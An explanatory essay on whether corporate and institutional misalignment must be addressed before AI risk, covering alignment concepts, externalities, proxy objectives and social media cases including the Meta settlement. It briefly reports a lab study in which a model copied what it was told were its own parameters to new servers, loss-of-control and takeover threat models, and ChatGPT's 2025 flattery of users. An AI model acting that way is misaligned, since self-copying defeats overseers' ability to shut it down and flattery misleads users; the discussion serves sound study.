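# Corporate incentives, the public good and AI risk: must present institutional failures be fixed first?

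## What the dispute is about

The dispute over corporate incentives and AI risk is about which of two problems society should deal with first. The older problem is that companies and governments often act against the public interest. The newer one is that artificial intelligence (AI) may become capable enough to escape human control and do enormous damage. People often ask why anyone should worry about aligning a future machine when nobody has aligned the companies building it.

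The question circulates widely outside academic writing. In a post titled *alignment problem*, one blogger asks whether society shouldn't tackle corporations that put profit over people "before worrying about hypothetical AI overlords". In another post, *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed* (2025), the same blogger calls the choice between the two worries a false dichotomy and treats the present failure to align corporations as a demonstration that people cannot solve alignment problems at all. The posts share a sentiment, but the first argument is about priorities while the second is about how the two problems are connected, and a person could accept the second while working on AI full time.

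### The basic terms

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend. In a well-known version of this definition by Paul Christiano, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, a system is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do" (quoted in Jasmine Sun's 2025 essay on jasmi.news). *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives an example of a small failure. A man tells his phone's assistant at eleven at night to call Jon, meaning his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", and the assistant calls his boss. Saying that software "tries" or "pursues" need not imply that it has an inner life. Korinek and Balwit call anything an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, and they apply the word to companies and governments too.

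Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For example, a system might copy itself to outside servers and keep working there after engineers switch off the original. In one laboratory study described in the International AI Safety Report, a model copied to new servers some code and parameters that the researchers had presented to it as its own. This falls far short of an escape, which according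 to the report would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Some think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time, while others regard human extinction as a plausible outcome.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would qualify, even if everyone survived its arrival. Such a tyranny might rely on perfectly obedient AI, so existential risk does not require loss of control. Loss of control could also do grave damage without being existential. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a much lower bar for "catastrophic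 risk". It applies the term where a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars of property damage.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The California statute defines the term more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Such numbers go out of date quickly, and the statute requires a state department to reassess the definitions every year.

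Institutional misalignment is a gap between what benefits an institution, in money, votes or standing, and what benefits the public. In companies, it is called corporate misalignment. A social network that lives on advertising has reason to keep people scrolling after they would rather stop. A minister may put off a safety rule because its costs come before the election and its benefits after. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* traces many of the world's ills to a gap between people's stated values and their actual intent, but institutional misalignment can occur without such hypocrisy. Everyone at the social network may sincerely want contented users and still have to answer to a superior for the advertising figures.

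### Two senses of "alignment"

Critics who ask why nobody has aligned the companies are using an engineering term in a different sense. Engineers usually call a system aligned if it reliably does its task as intended, whereas these critics call a company misaligned if its effects on society are bad, and they may well accept that it does exactly what its owners intend.

Korinek and Balwit call the two senses direct alignment and social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to third parties. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. In one of their examples, a developer wants a tool for screening job applications to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training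 data. The tool still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased. Direct alignment fails because the developer did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise the time and attention that people give to a social network. He learns that it is increasing political polarisation and does not change course. The model achieves the goal he gave it, but social alignment fails.

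Korinek and Balwit then retell Mark's story, but this time the polarisation dismays him. This version counts as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. The software and the polarisation are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell from the feed alone whether the failure was one of engineering or of institutions. But the system needs a better objective if Mark is dismayed, whereas if he is indifferent, he needs a law or some other reason to care.

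Social alignment also assumes that society has definite preferences, which it often does not. Korinek and Balwit therefore do not require a complete ranking of outcomes. Suppose people generally agree that A is better than both B and C, but disagree about whether B is better than C. A system that chooses B when A is available violates social alignment, but if only B and C are available, neither choice violates it. The same restriction ought to apply to companies. The demand that a company be aligned with the public is clear where people broadly agree, as they do about saving lives, and much less clear where they are divided.

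The International AI Safety Report uses "misaligned" broadly, for a system whose behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, object that the word now covers competing aims, and they distinguish three. Task Reliability means that a system does what people want. Social Judiciousness means that a system does not create or worsen undesirable social trends when people use it in its actual setting. A recommender that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, can succeed at Task Reliability but fail at Social Judiciousness. Takeover Avoidance concerns whether future systems more capable than people would optimise for undesirable effects in the world and hide this until nobody could interfere.

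Progress on one aim can be a setback on another. Making a language model state fewer falsehoods reduces misinformation, which advances Social Judiciousness. But it also makes the model more competent, which a researcher who fears takeover may not welcome without specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues add that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who prefer the other aims must find takeover implausible. This does not seem to follow. A person might think takeover quite possible and still put present harms first because those harms are certain, or because something can be done about them.

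LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, instead asks where misalignment comes from. LaCroix uses an old framework from economics in which a principal hands over a task to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf, as a manager does for owners. LaCroix locates misalignment between people and AI systems along three axes.

The objectives axis concerns the gap between the software's target and the real aim. Police forces that use software to predict crime want less crime, but the software learns from past arrests, which reflect where officers have patrolled. It sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests there, and the new arrests seem to confirm the prediction. The information axis concerns principals' inability to observe or verify what a system is doing, which can cause failures even when the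 objective is right. The principals axis concerns whose aims count. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", used unusually broadly to include developers, regulators and customers, from "stakeholders", everyone a system affects. LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are different people.

On this account, a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and badly aligned relative to another, and calling a complex system "aligned" makes no sense without specifying with whom. LaCroix proposes asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and concludes that alignment, in the wide sense of the word, is a problem of governance and cannot be left to engineering alone. The axes do not make the engineering easier, since a company with an impeccable public purpose could still build a system whose workings it cannot inspect.

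### Three claims that people run together

A convenient test case is a hypothetical company that sells an AI companion and adjusts it with each update to make conversations longer. Conversation length is then a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what matters, which here is whether the customer is better off.

Real products come close to this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by De Freitas and colleagues, who found companion apps that answer a user's goodbye with manipulative messages to prolong the chat. One app, Flourish, sent none, so the messages are a design choice, though one exception doesn't show that leaving them out is profitable. In April 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them absurdly. Sun points out that OpenAI was able to make the model less obsequious and eventually did. She thinks the misalignment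 was between the company's product goals and its safety interests. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, describes systems that optimise for the next interaction over long-term well-being. It reports that participants who recognised the flattery still felt drawn to it.

It is uncertain how much harm this causes. The International AI Safety Report finds the evidence early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use of AI companions with loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find reduced loneliness or no measurable effect on dependence. If the harm is real, the chatbot is aligned with its maker in the narrow sense but misaligned with society in the wide sense. Whether it is aligned with its users depends on whether we count their wish at midnight to keep talking or their wish the next morning that they had gone to bed.

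> The prerequisite claim: AI cannot be aligned, or cannot turn out well, unless institutions are aligned with society first.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) state this most directly in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, where they write that aligning AI with human values "means first aligning our economic system with these values". Elsewhere they make the much weaker claim that AI from a misaligned economy is "unlikely" to be aligned. Applied to the chatbot, the argument is that a company that earns its money by keeping users talking will use every better model to keep them talking longer, so the remedy has to start with how the company earns its money. The example supports the part of the claim about AI turning out well, but not the part about alignment in the narrow sense, because this company got the chatbot it wanted.

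> The present-first objection: existing institutional harms deserve attention before speculative AI catastrophe.

The claim that present institutional failures must be fixed first is about priorities. A 2023 article in The Conversation argues that AI safety should begin with existing harms, including bias, misuse and the exploitation of workers. It accepts that alignment research may be useful, and it does not argue that safe AI is impossible until those harms are gone. On this view, regulators should put the chatbot's lonely customers ahead of the possible victims of a machine that does not exist. People who hold this view often also make the distraction argument, which holds that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Whether it does is a factual question, and someone could rank present harms first without believing that it does.

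> The continuity claim: present institutional failures and future AI risk share causes, actors or remedies.

The second of the two blog posts makes a claim of this kind. So does *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which calls for aligning AI systems and institutions together. Unlike the prerequisite claim, this sets no order between the two. One of the paper's proposals is an intermediary that would pay suppliers according to how much they help their customers flourish, rather than through subscriptions or for engagement. The chatbot's maker would then earn more from a customer who did well than from one who stayed up late using it.

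A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a campaigner for children's safety online might accept only the present-first objection. She wants the government's few AI specialists to deal with companion chatbots now. She rejects the prerequisite claim because she believes a rule against chatbots manipulating users who say goodbye would solve most of the problem without changing the profit motive. She also thinks machine takeover is a fantasy that has nothing in common with her own concern.

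A safety engineer at a frontier developer might accept only the continuity claim. He takes the chatbot as evidence that the company releases whatever raises its usage figures, and he expects the same habit to decide whether it releases a system that could evade its operators. He still works on that later system, because the worst harm it could do is far greater than the chatbot's, and because he thinks good technical controls could hold even inside a badly run company.

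The prerequisite claim is harder to hold alone, because anyone who says that institutions must change first accepts some continuity between their present failures and future AI. An economist may be convinced, for example, that no powerful AI will turn out well until states stop racing one another for it. She can still regard the chatbot as a minor nuisance that need not come first, and deny that its subscription revenue has anything to do with the danger she fears, but she has to accept that the failures of states affect future AI.

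The same evidence would change these people's views by different amounts. Suppose long-term studies found that companion chatbots do not harm their users. The campaigner would lose her reason for putting the chatbots first. The engineer's view would change much less, since he worries about how the company decides what to release, and the economist would have no reason to change her mind about states.

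## How a company's interests depart from the public's

Companies that pursue profit usually benefit other people too. A baker earns money only by selling bread, and customers buy a loaf only if they would rather have it than the money, so both sides expect to gain from each sale even if the baker doesn't care about public nutrition. If the bread is stale or overpriced, customers can go to another baker. Profit is then a rough sign that people value what a company makes more than what it uses up in making it. This reasoning holds fairly well in much of the economy, so any account of corporate misalignment has to explain where it fails.

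The economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, the money has to come from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or employees through lower wages. Friedman thought such an executive was in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, although nobody had elected him to do either.

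He also doubted that executives would be good at it. Knowing how to run a company does not make a manager an expert on inflation, and if he holds down his prices to fight it, he may only cause shortages. If he gives up much profit, shareholders may dismiss him, and customers and workers may leave for less scrupulous rivals.

Friedman anticipated the complaint that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by democratic ones. This is a fair reply to an activist who has lost a vote, but it is weaker when the people harmed have no vote because they live in another country or have not been born.

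Friedman's rule holds only while the company "stays within the rules of the game", by which he meant open and free competition without deception or fraud. It therefore does not imply that whatever a company does for profit is good. He conceded that some matters need government because voluntary agreement cannot settle them, so he proposed a division of labour in which companies make money and the law deals with pollution.

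The argument therefore depends on several conditions. Buyers must know roughly what they are getting and be able to go elsewhere. The sale must not hurt outsiders, or the law must hold the company responsible for the harm. Companies must not have too much say in writing the rules that restrain them. A social network meets most of these conditions poorly. Users pay nothing, so the company's revenue comes from advertisers. A user who leaves has to leave behind the friends who stay. Some users are children, who are legally considered unable to judge most bargains for themselves.

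### Costs that fall on outsiders

Pollution is the textbook example of an externality. Suppose a factory spends $80 to make a machine and sells it for $100 to someone who values it at $105. The factory gains $20 and the buyer gains $5. But the smoke from making the machine does $30 of damage to the neighbours' health and property, so the sale leaves people as a whole $5 worse off. The sale goes ahead anyway because neither the factory nor the buyer pays for the damage.

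A filter that costs $10 per machine would prevent the damage. The factory has no financial reason to fit one, even though the neighbours would gain three times what it costs. If the government taxes the smoke at $30 per machine, fitting the filter becomes cheaper than paying the tax, and the factory's interest coincides with the public's again. None of this depends on the owner's character. Externalities can also be beneficial, as when rivals learn from a company's research without paying for it. Companies then do too little of the activity.

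Friedman would rely on a tax, not on managers, to control pollution. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept his premise that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken because they care about the effects on others. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would not want a company she owns shares in to do the same.

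Friedman's followers can answer that the company should make its profit and pay it out, so that shareholders can spend the money on good causes themselves. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed can be separated from the business, as with gifts to charity. But the answer fails when individuals cannot undo the damage, or can undo it only at greater expense. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder worried about such killings could donate her dividends to gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

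They express the point in a small model. A company can act in a clean or a dirty way. The dirty way earns more profit but does damage *d* to outsiders. Each shareholder gives some weight λ, between 0 and 1, to doing what is best for society, and feels responsible for a share of the consequences in proportion to her holding. She votes for the clean way if

> clean profit > dirty profit − λ*d*

For example, a company might earn $100 million in a dirty way that does $50 million of damage, or $80 million in a clean way that does none. The clean way is better for society, with a net gain of $80 million rather than $50 million. Shareholders would give up $20 million of profit to prevent $50 million of damage, so those who care about outsiders more than 40 per cent as much as about themselves would vote for the clean way. A manager who looks only at the share price will choose the dirty way even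 if every shareholder would have voted against it.

When a company makes a charitable gift, the profit it gives up exactly equals the good it does. No shareholder votes for such a gift, however much weight (λ) she puts on the welfare of others, because she can do equally well by giving on her own. Hart and Zingales thus reach Friedman's conclusion as a special case of their own model.

Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, and so will pay full price for shares in a dirty company if somebody else made it dirty. Other economists assume that ethical investors pay less for such shares, which would give managers a financial reason to behave well. Hart and Zingales think this is too optimistic, and propose that shareholders vote on company policy. They acknowledge that managers told to weigh ethical concerns may use them as cover for their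 own interests, since such concerns are harder to measure than profit. Their later article, *The New Corporate Governance*, reports a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including campaigns for actions that may lower a company's market value.

If they are right, part of the gap between profit and public benefit exists because nobody asks the owners what they want. In the model, shareholders also need less altruism to reject the dirty way when the damage is larger relative to the profit at stake. If the dirty way did $1 billion of damage for the same extra $20 million, they would need a λ of only 0.02. But they would have to believe the damage estimate, and when the harm is uncertain or in the future, owners may disagree about that far more than about ethics.

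### Harm greater than the company is worth

Courts can also make a company bear an external cost by ordering it to compensate the people it injures, but only up to the amount the company can pay. Economists who study law call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what it owes for the harm it has caused. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed the consequences using a theoretical model of accidents in which a potential injurer's assets are smaller than the harm it might do.

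In a later paper on the same problem, Shavell (2005) explains that people who can pay for all the harm they might cause have the right incentives. They engage in a dangerous activity only if its benefits exceed the expected harm, and they take the right amount of care. People with too few assets engage in it too often and take too little care, because their expected liability is less than the expected harm. The model is of individuals, but Shavell thinks many of its conclusions, though not all, should also apply to firms.

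Very large companies can be judgment proof too if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to do something with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $10 billion. A $2 billion safeguard would remove the danger. Society should want the safeguard because society would gain $8 billion on average.

The company cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 billion divided by 1,000, or $0.5 billion. The safeguard costs $2 billion, so a company that maximises expected profit will not buy it, even though the courts in this example work perfectly and the managers have the probabilities exactly right. At the same probability, the company would have to be worth $2 trillion for the safeguard to pay for itself. Once the harm exceeds $500 billion, the company loses the same amount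 whether the disaster costs the public $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

Real companies can be more or less cautious than this one. Managers may fear ruin more than the arithmetic implies, because it would end their careers, and a large enough disaster might also harm them and their families. But companies can also reduce what they stand to lose by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, or by borrowing so heavily that little remains for victims to collect. Some New York taxi owners borrowed against their medallions, the licences to operate a cab, even after courts had found them liable for accidents.

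Insurance can help with ordinary accidents if the insurer charges careless customers more. It cannot do much about a $10 trillion loss, because insurers also have limited funds. Making shareholders personally liable would increase the amount that could be recovered, but thousands of scattered shareholders may not be able to monitor a company well enough to make it safer. A rule requiring the $2 billion safeguard avoids the problem, because it applies before anyone is hurt and does not depend on what the company could pay afterwards. However, the regulator has to know what the safeguard is and whether it works.

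Shareholders like those Hart and Zingales describe could also close the gap. Without the safeguard, the public bears $9.5 billion of expected harm that the company will never pay for. Buying the safeguard costs the owners a net $1.5 billion. They would vote for it if they gave harm to others at least about 0.16 of the weight they give their own losses, which seems a modest requirement. But someone would have to ask them to vote on it, and they would have to believe that the 1-in-1,000 chance is real.

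### Targets that stand in for what matters

A company can act against the public's interests even when the people running it want what the public wants. They have to instruct employees and machines, usually by setting a proxy objective, such as profit or time on site, because what matters is harder to measure. Many people have observed that such targets become poor guides when pursued hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked exactly when this must happen.

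In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but can act only through a machine, called a robot. Since she cannot list everything she cares about, she gives it a target that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on the target, but a resource constraint prevents it from raising every attribute at once. The attributes she left out use up resources that could go towards the ones in the target, so the robot can reduce them without any malice.

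Their example is a system that ranks posts for a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and her overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so she puts only revenue and engagement quality in the target. The website starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high.

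The following illustration uses their sum and their constraint with made-up starting values, and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the target | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

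Pursuing the target helps at first, because revenue starts very low and raising it is worth a small loss of diversity. After the best point, the loss of diversity outweighs each further gain in revenue, and the designer ends up worse off than if she had never switched the system on. Someone who watched only revenue would see it rise throughout and could not tell when the overall result began to get worse.

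Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this result generalises beyond the example. If the optimisation settles, it drives every attribute outside the target to its minimum. Whether this is disastrous depends on two further conditions. The first is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold where each extra unit of something benefits people less than the last. The second is that at least one attribute outside the target can fall low enough to do serious damage. When both hold, the designer's utility eventually falls below any given level, for every incomplete target and every method of optimising it.

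They also examine two remedies. The robot could leave everything outside its target as it found it, so that a higher score means a better outcome, but this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Alternatively, the designer could check the results at regular intervals and change the target or switch the robot off. This guarantees improvement only if the robot does not waste resources, the designer chooses the attributes that currently matter most, the world changes slowly enough for her to react, and she keeps the power to intervene. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a paper from March 2026, lists their work among its examples of limiting how hard a system optimises.

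A target can mislead even when it differs only slightly from the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should reach a final goal through an intermediate one. If the target gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate stage, the agent can earn the most reward by staying there forever, because going on to the final goal means a long wait before the next reward. Similarly, a company might start measuring time spent on its website because people who enjoy the site stay longer, and end up keeping them there whether or not they enjoy it.

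Companies do not pursue a target as relentlessly as the robot does. Staff notice that something is wrong, customers leave and legislators act, and any of these can change the target before the total has fallen very far. The theorem does not show how soon the harm begins or how large it will be in a real business. It also assumes a designer who cares about all four attributes. An owner who cares only about revenue makes no mistake in choosing it as the target, and better measurements of well-being would not by themselves lead him to change it.

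### What happened on social media

Social media companies have used targets of this kind for years on a very large scale, and outsiders have been able to see some of the results. To judge this record, we need to know why harmful designs stayed in use. Sometimes nobody at the company understood the harm, which is a failure of knowledge. Sometimes people understood it, but correcting it would have cost the company money, which is a failure of incentive. Sometimes people wanted to correct it but lacked the power, which is a failure of authority. More research helps when a company doesn't understand the harm, but it does little when the company already has the research and doesn't want to act on it.

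In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking of its news feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, such as comments and exchanges between friends, over passive viewing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. On its face, the change was an attempt to replace a crude target with a better one, much as a designer might add engagement quality to a revenue target.

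In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published reports based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. According to the Journal, Facebook's staff had warned that a change in how the company ranked posts rewarded angry and divisive ones, because they attract comments and shares. The Journal also reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend a proposed correction widely if it would noticeably reduce comments and shares. Facebook replied that divisions in society long predated the ranking change, and that it had made corrections for some kinds of content.

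If the Journal's account is accurate, the cause of the failure changed over time. In 2018 the company probably did not know that it would make people angry, since a company that intended to do so would hardly have announced that it expected them to use the site less. Once staff had reported the effect, the problem became one of incentive, because correcting it threatened the figure by which the company measured success. The staff also lacked the authority to order the change themselves.

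#### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The Facebook documents came from inside one company, and a journalist selected them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's algorithm predicted which tweets a user would engage with, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering, and showed those first. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users who followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

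This design separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of users' decisions about whom to follow, which earlier studies had confused. Milli and colleagues point out, for instance, that later research found viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, though many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical tweet lies from the average. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. Tweets that the algorithm chose were more partisan than the most recent ones and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading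 them, by 0.17. Readers also felt slightly happier, as the researchers had expected, and, unexpectedly, angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, they preferred the algorithm's choices very slightly, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less than the most recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. The algorithm therefore increased what the company was targeting while, at least for political content, giving users less of what they said they wanted.

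Showing Twitter's users the tweets they say they want might still leave the public more divided. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by re-ranking each person's tweets according to his or her stated preferences. The new feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, and many of the people who suffer from political hatred never open the app. In that case, in Korinek and Balwit's terms, direct alignment would improve without a matching improvement in social alignment. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank, and a variant that used hostility to break ties did better.

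The audit does not establish lasting harm. It covers one short period, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. People also read tweets differently when a questionnaire follows each one. Milli and colleagues cite experiments in which Guess and others changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and found no significant effect on users' polarisation over up to three months. Such experiments may miss effects on what people write. If angry posts attract attention, people learn to write them and the chronological feed becomes angrier too, though nobody has shown how large that effect is.

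Twitter's failure seems to have been mostly ignorance, which the company had little reason to correct. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms rarely ask users what they want and rely instead on what users click. Surveys cost money, and acting on the answers might produce a feed that people use less. Nothing in the audit indicates that Twitter's managers knew of these effects and hid them.

#### The cases against Meta

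In October 2023, 42 American state attorneys general made that accusation in legal action against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023) reports the Virginia attorney general's account of the allegations. The states alleged that Meta designed features to keep young people using its apps compulsively and profited by selling their attention to advertisers. Meta allegedly knew that many young users suffered anxiety, depression and eating disorders in connection with heavy use, but told the public that the apps were mostly safe. The states also alleged that Meta knew millions of children under 13 used Instagram daily, contrary to its own policy, and collected their data without their parents' consent.

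Some of these allegations concern deception, and Friedman's defence of profit excludes deception and fraud. If the states were right, Meta's conduct would fail by his standard too, and condemning it would not require a theory of corporate social responsibility. A harmful feature that the company had described honestly would be different, because adults at least could decide for themselves whether to use it.

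The documents Haugen copied had already made part of this case public. According to one internal slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook objected that the figure referred to girls who already reported such issues, and that for most problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both sides relied on teenagers' own reports, which are a good reason to investigate further but cannot show how the same girls would have felt without Instagram.

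The wider evidence is also disputed. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in December 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. Social media could still seriously harm a minority of heavy or vulnerable users even if its average effect is close to zero, especially if other users benefit. But an average effect that small makes it harder to say how much of the general decline in teenagers' mental health a company should be held responsible for.

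The states' federal case went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Meta had already lost two similar cases that year, in Santa Fe and Los Angeles, according to ΑΝΑΤΟΛΗ's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to testify in defence of the company's record, and the jury was expecting to hear from Zuckerberg. On 26 August, after about a week of trial, the two sides announced a settlement that resolved the claims of 47 states, including some outside the original suit. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved it after pressing the lawyers on its details.

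The widely reported figure of $17 billion is a maximum. ΑΝΑΤΟΛΗ reports that Meta guaranteed $11.7 billion in ten annual payments and will pay another $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent restrictions. *Elder Fraud Risk And Pleading Lessons From Meta Cases* (Gilfix and Gicqueau, 2026) puts the maximum at $16.68 billion. Law360's total of $17.1 billion includes another $459 million to settle claims over Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that gathered data on tens of millions of Facebook users for election campaigns.

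Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement's guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly two days of revenue. The states had sought up to $200 billion, about one year's revenue, so Meta's ability to pay probably does not explain why the settlement was so much smaller. By settling, both sides gave up the chance of a better result at trial to avoid the risk of a worse one.

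Meta admitted no wrongdoing and continues to deny the allegations. The Oakland trial therefore produced no finding that the company knew of the harm and hid it, or that its apps caused the harm. A company may settle even a weak case because trials are expensive and juries are unpredictable. The settlement sum is not a measure of the damage, which could be larger or smaller.

The changes to the product may matter more than the money. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must silence notifications during school hours, hide the number of "likes" on minors' posts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer young users a feed that isn't personalized by an algorithm. An independent auditor will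 have wide access to information and may talk to the attorneys general.

A fixed payment for past conduct does little to change the next design decision, except as a warning, because the company still earns more when a teenager stays longer. A night-time block changes the result whatever the company earns, because it stops the company from pursuing its engagement target for six hours of the night. Like the remedy in which the robot must leave certain attributes unchanged, the block avoids the need to quantify the value of a teenager's sleep.

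The settlement also suggests that Meta's incentives depend on what its rivals do. Meta's chief legal officer, C. J. Mahoney, said that success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". The claim is convenient for a defendant, but it is reflected in the terms. If the rivals agree to similar steps, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. NPR interprets the arrangement as an apparent attempt to reduce the competitive harm to Meta if they do not. A company that limits teenagers' use on its own may lose them to TikTok without improving their sleep. Even managers who wanted to do right would therefore have had a reason to wait, and AI developers racing one another could be in a similar position.

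Outside the company, too, the government lacked clear authority to act. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers complained that the states had obtained concessions that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court had imposed them. The American constitution protects speech, and rules about what a website may show, and when, can violate that protection. Critics saw the settlement as an abuse of the states' bargaining power, while supporters such as Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, saw it as securing many of the protections they had long sought from legislatures. Either way, Friedman's division of labour was not working as he described it, because the government could not be sure it had the power to write the rules.

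Shareholders could hardly have filled the gap. Hart and Zingales recommend that owners vote on such questions, partly because court rulings prevent the political process from settling some of them. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so he can outvote the other owners on how the company treats teenagers.

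## Whether corporations are already misaligned superintelligences

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model raises its score by sacrificing whatever its target leaves out, and a company that pursues revenue can do the same. Some writers go further and argue that a large corporation already is an artificial intelligence, one that runs on people and paperwork instead of computer chips. It can do things that no single person can, and it pursues profit, which is at best a proxy for the public good. A superintelligence far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of mental work. If corporations meet that definition, people have been living with misaligned superintelligences for generations.

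### Corporations as artificial agents

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) starts from a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation fits this definition. It has goals, makes plans and spends resources on them. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, also applies the concept to corporations.

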